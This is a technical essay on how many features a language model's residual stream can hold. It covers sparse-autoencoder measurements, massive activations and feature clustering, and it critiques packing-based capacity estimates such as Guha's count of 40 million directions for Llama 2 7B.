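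For the token embeddings of BERT, TinyStories and GPT-2-type models, these measures gave values within the accurate range and far below those for normally distributed data. The number of active features grew more slowly than the width. In four BERT models, the first and last layers were the sparsest. Deng and colleagues warn that the method may fail when features far outnumber dimensions, because sparse sums then start to look normally distributed. The example layer, with 244 features per dimension and 50 active features, would be outside the tested range for both quantities.

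Sparse autoencoders have since become the usual tool, but most of them don't measure $k$. A TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest readouts on each input and sets the rest to zero, so its designer fixes $k$ before training. The Qwen team at Alibaba released a large set of TopK autoencoders in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), one for each layer and setting. The table shows some of them.

| Model | Width $d$ | Dictionary entries | Active entries $k$ |
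|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,048 | 32,768 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 65,536 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5,120 | 81,920 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, smaller dictionary | 2,048 | 32,768 | 50 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, larger dictionary | 2,048 | 131,072 | 100 |

Two dictionaries for the same layer of Qwen3-8B have 50 and 100 active entries per input, so neither number measures the layer itself. Other designs let the number vary between inputs. In the JumpReLU autoencoders that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained for Google's Gemma 3 models in *Gemma Scope 2*, each entry has its own cut-off. The average number of active entries results from training, but it depends on how strongly the training loss penalises activity, which the designers also choose.

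The choice strongly affects capacity. Qwen3-8B has the same width as the example layer. By the earlier estimate for a cut-off at one half, a layer of that width storing 65,536 features would average 0.2 false positives per input with 50 features active, and 45 with 100 active. A factor-of-two uncertainty in $k$ therefore makes the number of features the layer can hold at one false positive per input uncertain by a factor of about 220.

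### How much do the active entries explain?

Reconstruction error gives some idea of whether $k$ is large enough. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares five kinds of autoencoder on Pythia-160M, which has 768 dimensions, using dictionaries of about 3,000 entries with 32 active. The autoencoders explained between 84 and 96 per cent of the variance. Matching pursuit, the step-by-step method, explained the most, but 874 entries in its dictionary were duplicates. The error thus depends on the decoder as well as on $k$.

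Explained variance can also be misleading. Language models write extremely large values into a few dimensions at a few token positions, which researchers call massive activations. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these put 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of ten models along a single direction. An autoencoder that reproduces this direction explains most of the variance even if it does badly on everything else. If a share $w$ of the variance lies along the direction and the autoencoder reproduces it almost perfectly, then

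$$\text{unexplained share of the rest} \approx \frac{\text{unexplained share of the total}}{1-w}.$$

The autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the rest unexplained. The unexplained share of the rest was about 14 per cent for GPT-2 and ranged from 12 to 33 per cent across the models tested. Each autoencoder had 64 active entries and four dictionary entries per dimension.

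The remainder could consist of many weak features outside the top 64, in which case the real $k$ is higher, or of structure that a short sum of fixed directions cannot describe. Reconstruction error alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

Massive activations are also an extreme case of the unequal values that increase interference. The theory applies to them only if readout vectors are nearly perpendicular to the dominant direction or the large values occur at only a few positions. The second condition largely holds in Llama-3.1-8B, where excluding the first token of each text lowers the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97 to 3 per cent, but not in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the share stays at 99.7 per cent.

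### Directions that cluster by meaning

Learned directions depend on what they represent. Anthropic's researchers found that in a dictionary of about 34 million entries for Claude 3 Sonnet, the entries closest to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge include those for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are also in San Francisco. Independent random directions would not be grouped by meaning in this way.

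Clusters increase interference when neighbouring features occur together. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, measured the overlaps among 22 directions for words starting with "a". They took the directions from a 32,768-entry dictionary they had learned from a Google embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector of 3,072 numbers. The median overlap was 0.144, eight times the typical overlap of random directions in 3,072 dimensions. If seven active features each overlapped with an absent one by this much, with the same sign, they would raise its readout to about 1, as if it were present. Features for words starting with "ab" and "ap" rarely coincide because they describe different words, but features for places in San Francisco would coincide in a text about the city.

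Prieto and colleagues explained such clusters as a property of the network, which stores related features along overlapping directions because they help reconstruct one another. Peng and colleagues suggest that clusters can instead be a product of the autoencoder. When a dictionary has too few entries, or too few active ones, it does better by merging a general feature with a specific one. In a 2,048-entry dictionary, the learned direction for "starts with ab" was roughly 0.85 times an "ab" direction plus 0.36 times an "a" direction, and the one for "starts with ap" was roughly 0.84 times an "ap" direction plus 0.34 times the same "a" direction. Even if the three underlying directions are perpendicular, the shared "a" component gives the two learned directions an overlap of $0.36 \times 0.34$, or about 0.12.

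If this explanation is right, the overlaps should disappear in a sufficiently large dictionary. With 131,072 entries, the median overlap among the "a" directions was 0.008. This supports the explanation for this family of features, although the larger dictionary also had twice as many active entries (128 instead of 64). Some clusters may still exist in the model itself, particularly in residual streams, where Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the idea.

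### Features that occupy several dimensions

A feature with one direction can vary only in strength, but some properties seem to need more than one direction. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 represents the days of the week on a circle, in calendar order, and the months on another. They grouped sparse-autoencoder directions by their overlaps, reconstructed the activations using one group at a time and looked at the resulting shapes.

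These arrangements would fail any strict packing test. Seven evenly spaced directions in a plane are about 51 degrees apart, so neighbouring days overlap by 0.62, and neighbouring months overlap by 0.87. But a circle makes it easy to compute "three days later", because adding days is a rotation. The week can be counted as seven features, two coordinates or one two-dimensional feature, and the choice changes the feature count $m$ but not the network.

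It is unclear how many features need more than one direction. Engels and colleagues looked through about 2,000 groups of directions in Mistral 7B, and only the groups for days and months were clearly interesting. Their method relied on people recognising shapes in two-dimensional plots, so it could easily have missed others. Shi and colleagues likewise conclude that the known examples show that the one-direction-per-feature description sometimes fails, but not how often.

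Peng and colleagues argue that many curved shapes are compatible with ordinary features. If several features with perpendicular directions become active in a regular order, each fading as the next grows, the activation vector traces a curve. They found small sets of entries that together reproduce such curves for dates and colours. Under this description, the curve comes from how the features' values vary together, and the directions need not overlap.

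### Can researchers count the features?

The number of dictionary entries is a poor estimate of $m$ because the experimenter picks it in advance, usually as a multiple of the width. *Qwen-Scope* uses 16 or 64 entries per dimension, and Delisle and Tan use four. Totals over a whole model are even harder to interpret. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses separate dictionaries for the residual stream, attention outputs and neuron outputs of Qwen3 models. The residual stream carries features from layer to layer, so one feature can appear in many dictionaries.

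The dictionary entries also vary between training runs. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on the same activations from different random starting points and counted two entries as a match if their directions had a cosine of at least 0.7. Between 44 and 68 per cent of entries had a match in another run. In the five models most affected by massive activations, the matching rate was only 5 to 11 per cent for the 50 entries whose removal most damaged predictions, because the autoencoders had rebuilt the dominant direction from a different combination of entries in each run. Removing that direction before training raised the matching rate of the top 50 to at least 73 per cent, but the rate for the whole dictionary stayed between 44 and 68 per cent.

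*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. Good scores on standard tests therefore do not settle whether an autoencoder's entries belong to the model.

Peng and colleagues, who also proved the width bound for linear readout, propose that there is nevertheless a fixed list of "atomic" features. They assume that every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most $K$ of $M$ feature directions with non-negative values, and that no combination of up to $2K$ directions comes close to cancelling. If every set of $K$ features occurs together with sufficiently varied values, they prove that the list is unique in the sense that no other dictionary describes all the activations exactly with fewer active entries, and any dictionary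 with fewer than $M$ entries must sometimes use at least $2K$ of them.

In one example, a very small dictionary could merge "tree" and "sidewalk" into one entry, but describing a tree without a sidewalk would then take a second entry that cancels the sidewalk. This dictionary would be no smaller than one that lists "tree" and "sidewalk" separately, and it would need two entries instead of one to describe a tree alone. The argument relies on the strong assumption that features can occur in any combination, which mutually exclusive features, such as French and German in a short text, violate.

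According to a second theorem, a dictionary that is too small should recover the most common atomic features, up to a limit set by the total frequency of the features it has no room for. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $1/i^\alpha$ with $\alpha > 1$, a dictionary of $m$ entries is guaranteed to recover on the order of $m^{1-1/\alpha}$ of them. For $\alpha = 2$ and 131,072 entries, this is about 360 times an unknown constant. In simulations, dictionaries recovered a much larger share than the theorem guarantees.

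This leads to predictions that could have failed. Peng and colleagues tested them on the Google model and on an embedding model with 4,096 dimensions, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries:

- Features from small dictionaries should persist in larger ones. About 70 per cent of the directions in the 4,096-entry dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary.
- Dictionaries trained on different texts should share features. Between 26 and 59 per cent of directions matched, compared with at most 15 per cent for directions from principal component analysis.
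- Large dictionaries should recover both general and specific features. Recovery of known hierarchies, such as places within countries, was best at the two largest sizes. Some general features disappeared at medium sizes and then returned.

The results make it more plausible that a fixed set of features exists, but they do not measure how many there are. In principle, the number is $M$, the size of the smallest dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly with $K$ active entries. To find it, researchers would need to know $K$ and enlarge the dictionary until further entries added nothing new. Real autoencoders leave an error at every size, and at 131,072 entries the dictionaries were still gaining specific features. $K$ is also hard to choose. Peng and colleagues mention a proposal to tune it until the learned directions are as close to perpendicular as possible, but this assumes the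 geometry that researchers would want to test when evaluating a packing argument.

The persistence test doesn't show more features than dimensions, because 70 per cent of 4,096 is fewer than either model's width. A comparison between the two models comes closer to showing this. Their largest dictionaries contained about 11,000 pairs of entries whose activations had a correlation of at least 0.7 across texts, which is more than three features per dimension for the Google model. But some of these pairs could be mixtures that both dictionaries formed because the same features occur together in the texts. The number of pairs also rises to 27,000 if the required correlation is lowered to 0.5.

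## How far can packing arguments support capacity estimates for residual streams?

Packing arguments show that a residual stream has room for far more feature directions than dimensions, and they rule out some guarantees about reading features back. They don't give the number of features a stream can hold, because that also depends on how many features are active, how strong they are and how later layers read them. Guha's estimate of 40 million directions for Llama 2 7B is the most detailed attempt to get a count without this information.

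### From token embeddings to 40 million directions

Guha uses the overlaps between every two of a model's token embeddings to estimate how much interference the model can accept. In many models most of these overlaps are close to zero, with a longer tail on the positive side. The tail contains related tokens, such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats", whose overlap is probably useful. Guha treats the rest of the overlap as incidental and takes its upper edge, set at the mean plus two standard deviations, as the limit. For Llama 2 7B this limit is 0.0645.

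Four formulas turn this tolerance, $\varepsilon$, into a count for $d = 4{,}096$.

| Number of directions | Basis | Count for Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| $e^{d\varepsilon^2/8}$ | Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma | 8 |
| $e^{d\varepsilon^2/3.03}$ | Fit to random directions | 277 |
| $d\,e^{d\varepsilon^2/1.293}$ | Fit to optimised directions, one constant | 2.2 billion |
| Similar form, four constants | Fit to optimised directions | 40 million |

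Guha argues for moving down the table because Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, far more than 8 or 277. Guha concludes that training has found arrangements that pack many more directions than chance would.

To imitate such arrangements, Guha started from random vectors and adjusted them to reduce the sum of their overlaps, each raised to a power between 40 and 60. The largest overlaps dominate this sum, so the procedure mostly pushes the closest pairs apart. The sets contained 2,000 to 32,000 vectors in 32 to 4,096 dimensions. A formula with the ratio $m/d$ inside the logarithm had an average error of 8 per cent, compared with 975 per cent for one with $m$ alone. Using the ratio makes sense because the first $d$ directions can be exactly perpendicular.

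### Extrapolating the fitted formulas

The two formulas for optimised directions fit the same data almost equally well, but their estimates for Llama 2 7B differ by a factor of 54. The gap is much larger at 8,192 dimensions and a tolerance of 0.09, where the four-constant formula gives $2\times10^{14}$ directions and the one-constant formula gives about $10^{26}$.

The disagreement comes from extrapolation. In 4,096 dimensions, the largest optimised set had about 8 vectors per dimension, with a maximum overlap of about 0.025. The estimate for Llama 2 7B is nearly 10,000 vectors per dimension at an overlap of 0.0645.

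Guha's count is also very sensitive to the tolerance. In 8,192 dimensions, raising the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.09 increases the count from $2.4\times10^8$ to $2.0\times10^{14}$. Guha acknowledges that this makes the absolute numbers unreliable.

Guha's count is roughly a lower bound, not the upper bound Guha calls it, because it comes from a fit to optimised sets and a better method may find more directions. For instance, with no overlap above 1/64 in 4,096 dimensions, the four-constant formula gives about 9,500 directions, but the sets of perpendicular bases show that 8.4 million fit.

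The lemma's figure of 8 is also only the number of directions it guarantees, and the true maximum can be much higher. The 4,096 coordinate axes already exceed 8 without overlapping, so the fact that a vocabulary of 32,000 also exceeds 8 is not evidence against chance.

### Typical overlaps and the largest overlap

The formulas require every pair in a set to overlap by no more than the tolerance, but the tolerance here is the mean overlap plus two standard deviations, which many pairs exceed. If the overlaps were normally distributed, about 2.3 per cent of them would exceed it, or about 12 million of the 512 million pairs of tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary. The embeddings therefore don't form the kind of packing that the formulas describe.

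We can check what this mismatch does by applying the same procedure to 32,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions. Their overlaps have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/64, so the tolerance comes out at 2/64, or 0.031. The formula that Guha fitted to random directions then gives

$$e^{4096\times0.03125^2/3.03} = e^{4/3.03} \approx 4 .$$

The procedure thus implies that random directions can form a set of only 4, although we started with 32,000 of them. The width makes no difference, because a tolerance of $2/\sqrt d$ always gives $d\varepsilon^2 = 4$. With this method, the vocabulary would exceed the formula's count even if the embeddings were random.

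Random directions also fail at Llama 2's tolerance of 0.0645. The largest overlap among 32,000 of them would be about 0.095, and about 19,000 pairs would exceed the tolerance.

The token embeddings of Llama 2 7B are less evenly spread than random directions. Their mean squared overlap equals the square of the mean overlap plus the square of the standard deviation. If the mean plus two standard deviations is 0.0645, the mean squared overlap is at least $0.0645^2/5$, or 0.00083, which is 3.4 times the random level of 1/4,096. The same calculation gives at least 1.5 times the random level for each of the 45 models in Guha's list.

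This removes the reason for choosing the formulas for optimised directions, since the embeddings show no sign that training packs directions more tightly than chance. The embeddings may still be well trained, because tokens with related meanings may benefit from overlapping, and an overlap that all tokens share may do little harm.

### Is the count useful for comparing models?

Guha cautions that the two-standard-deviation rule is a heuristic, and that the idea that token embeddings reveal the tolerance of the whole residual stream is a hypothesis. Guha also notes that the analysis leaves out layer normalisation (the rescaling of activation vectors before a layer reads them) and the way many models encode word positions. Guha argues that the count is still useful for comparing models, because a model with room for $10^8$ directions has more room than one with room for $10^6$.

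The comparison would be informative if the tolerance measured how much interference each model can handle. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B both have 8,192 dimensions, but their tolerances are 0.0996 and 0.0441. Guha estimates that they have room for $8\times10^{15}$ and 44 million directions, a ratio of almost 200 million. Guha suggests that Llama 2 70B is an outlier because of something particular to its training or architecture. But the method can't distinguish a model that can handle more interference from one whose token embeddings overlap more.

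The same problem appears in less extreme cases. Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B both have 4,096 dimensions, but the larger model's count is about an eighth of the smaller one's. Among models of equal width, the count depends only on how much their token embeddings overlap, and more overlap gives a higher count.

Guha also found that wider models tend to have lower tolerances, and suggested that they may trade capacity for more reliable readouts. Some of this trend would occur even with random embeddings, for which the tolerance is $2/\sqrt d$ and falls from 0.044 at 2,048 dimensions to 0.022 at 8,192.

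Another difficulty is that some models have two sets of token vectors, one for reading tokens in and one for predicting them at the output. In these models, Guha found that the two vectors for a token are nearly perpendicular and that overlaps are distributed differently in the two sets. Both sets lie in the space of the residual stream, so it is unclear which should supply the tolerance. Guha gives no count for the 14 of the 45 models whose tolerance is above 0.2, most of which use one matrix for both purposes. The 14 include OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, which evidently works well despite the large overlaps.

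Testing the central assumption would require measuring overlaps between feature directions in the middle layers, which Guha proposes as future work. These directions are more relevant than the token embeddings, but measuring their overlaps would still not show how much overlap the next layer can handle.

### "Billions of concepts" in 12,000 dimensions

The packing argument reached a wider audience in September 2025, when an article was posted to Hacker News under the title *Language Models Pack Billions of Concepts into 12k Dimensions*. The article used the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma to argue that GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions could accommodate millions of concepts, and concluded that current widths offer "more than adequate capacity for representing human knowledge and reasoning".

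The "billions" in the title are correct as a count of directions. In 12,288 dimensions, with every pair at least 85 degrees apart, the formula for drawing random directions all at once guarantees about 14 billion directions, and adding directions one at a time guarantees about $10^{20}$. Luisto calculates that at a tolerance of 0.1, a direct application of the lemma guarantees more directions than there are coordinate axes only above about 29,700 dimensions.

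The article also claimed room for as many as $10^{200}$ directions, which is impossible at the angle it implies. It got this number by replacing the constant 8 in the lemma's formula with 0.2, which corresponds to a minimum angle of about 85 degrees. The Kabatianskii–Levenshtein bound, a classical upper limit on spherical codes, allows only about $10^{73}$ directions at that angle, ignoring lower-order terms.

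A commenter called cgadski, replying to lawrenceyan's post, pointed out that the article had measured the constant in experiments, but its graph didn't make clear which axis showed the number of vectors and which the number of dimensions. The value of 0.2 may have come from either 30,000 vectors in two dimensions or two vectors in 30,000 dimensions. Neither experiment is much evidence about $10^{200}$ vectors in 12,288 dimensions.

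The article was a response to a video by the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown that also tried to find many nearly perpendicular vectors by optimisation. Luisto notes that the video's method minimised the average overlap but left some pairs with very large overlaps. Guha's tolerance involves a similar confusion between typical pairs and the worst pair.

cgadski's reply connects packing with communication. Suppose we want to send one symbol by transmitting $d$ numbers over a noisy channel. A simple way is to assign each symbol in the alphabet its own vector from a set of exponentially many nearly perpendicular vectors. The receiver then picks the vector closest to the noisy signal.

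In this picture only one symbol is sent at a time, but a residual stream has to carry many features at once. With a cut-off at one half, the example layer has room for about 330,000 features if 50 are active at once, and about $10^{257}$ if only one is active. The enormous numbers in popular accounts are closer to the figure for one active feature.

Another commenter, yorwba, objected that the article overestimated how much error would be acceptable in practice. This objection applies to every packing estimate that starts from a tolerance on overlap, because the count doesn't determine which tolerance to choose.

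### What the geometry does establish

The 8.4 million directions from the perpendicular bases are on the scale of the millions of features that researchers have extracted from language models, so the case that geometry is no obstacle doesn't depend on Guha's estimate.

Packing arguments can also prove that some kinds of readout are impossible. If a tied linear readout must be accurate to within one half on every input with 50 active features, and no overlap may exceed 0.01, at most 6,936 directions fit in 4,096 dimensions. Allowing a few larger overlaps raises this limit only to about 8,700. With $m$ directions in $d$ dimensions, a feature's 50 largest overlaps must still total at most one half, so its squared overlaps, including the overlap of 1 with itself, add up to at most $1 + \tfrac14 + 0.0001\,m$. The argument behind the Welch bound requires this sum to average at least $m/d$. A million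 feature directions therefore cannot meet this guarantee. This result is firm because we derived the condition on overlaps from a stated number of active features, range of values, readout and error.

The bound doesn't rule out a million features in a layer that only has to work on most inputs, or in one that uses a threshold. Shi and colleagues capture these distinctions with the packing degree, the number of features per dimension that a given class of decoders can recover to a stated accuracy. In their example of two rare yes-or-no features in one dimension, the packing degree is 2 if any decoder is allowed. With the same feature directions, it is 0 if the decoder has to be linear and explain more than half the variance.

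### The inputs of a usable estimate

An estimate for a residual stream needs at least the following information:

- **The number of active features.** This has to include every feature present in the stream at that point, whether or not the next layer uses it.
- **The feature values.** A few strong features can cause more interference than many weak ones.
- **The readout.** A linear readout, a threshold and an iterative decoder have different limits.
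- **The acceptable error.** One has to say how many mistakes are allowed and whether the limit applies to most inputs or to all of them.
- **The other contents of the stream.** Token embeddings, information about position and the outputs of earlier layers all share the same dimensions.

For random directions and a fixed cut-off, these inputs fit into a simple formula. Let $S$ be the sum of the squared values of everything active in the stream, $\theta$ the cut-off, and $F$ the average number of false positives one accepts per input. If $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$, the number of features is about

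$$m \approx \frac{F}{Q\!\left(\theta\sqrt{d/S}\right)} .$$

The first row of the table is for a layer with 4,096 dimensions, 50 active features of value 1, a cut-off at 0.5 and one false positive per input. Each later row changes one of these settings.

| Change | Number of features |
|---|---|
| None | 330,000 |
| 25 active features | 13 billion |
| 100 active features | 1,500 |
| One of the 50 features has value 5 | 10,000 |
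| Cut-off at 0.62 | 100 million |
| Ten false positives per input | 3.3 million |
| An added token embedding of length 3 | 64,000 |

The last row shows why the space that token embeddings occupy is hard to express as a number of directions. Guha subtracts two directions for each token in the vocabulary, or 64,000 of the 40 million, which hardly changes the total. But absent tokens add no interference, and normally only one token embedding is present at each position. The interference from that embedding depends on how long it is compared with the features, and whether earlier layers have removed it from the stream.

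A feature that an early layer writes for a much later layer also adds interference to every readout in between. Anything in the activation vector that a feature list leaves out adds interference too. If the 50 known features account for two thirds of the squared length and the rest behaves like noise, $S$ rises from 50 to 75 and the count falls to about 9,000.

The formula also assumes that feature directions are spread like random ones and that features are active independently. Neither assumption holds exactly in trained networks. The formula estimates only how many features the layer can store, so the limit on how many it can compute still applies separately.

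### Uncertainty about the number of active features

In the table, doubling the number of active features divides the count by about 220, and halving it multiplies the count by about 40,000. The published dictionaries for Qwen3-8B use 50 and 100 active entries, so a factor of two seems a realistic uncertainty in the number of active features.

Measuring the number of active features more precisely would still leave a wide range of capacity estimates. If we knew that the number was between 45 and 55, the estimate would range from 1.1 million features to 125,000.

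Capacity estimates also depend on how the number of active features changes as a model stores more features. If it stays at 50, the bound $d \ge 8k\ln m$ allows 28,000 features in 4,096 dimensions and about 780 million in 8,192, the exponential growth that packing arguments lead people to expect. This bound is stricter than the formula for $m$ above, which gives 330,000 features in 4,096 dimensions.

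But each additional feature also has to be active on some inputs. Suppose instead that each feature is active on one input in 20,000, regardless of $m$. The number of active features then grows with $m$, and the same bound allows about 760,000 features in 4,096 dimensions and 1.4 million in 8,192, so doubling the width roughly doubles the count. Elhage and colleagues made a similar point when they compared their networks with compressed sensing, where the number of recoverable features grows linearly with the width, by a factor that depends on sparsity.

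Real features probably fall between these cases. As a model gets larger, the most useful features to add are likely to be rarer than those it already has, so the number active at once should grow more slowly than the total. How much more slowly depends on how often each feature occurs in text, which a packing count doesn't include.
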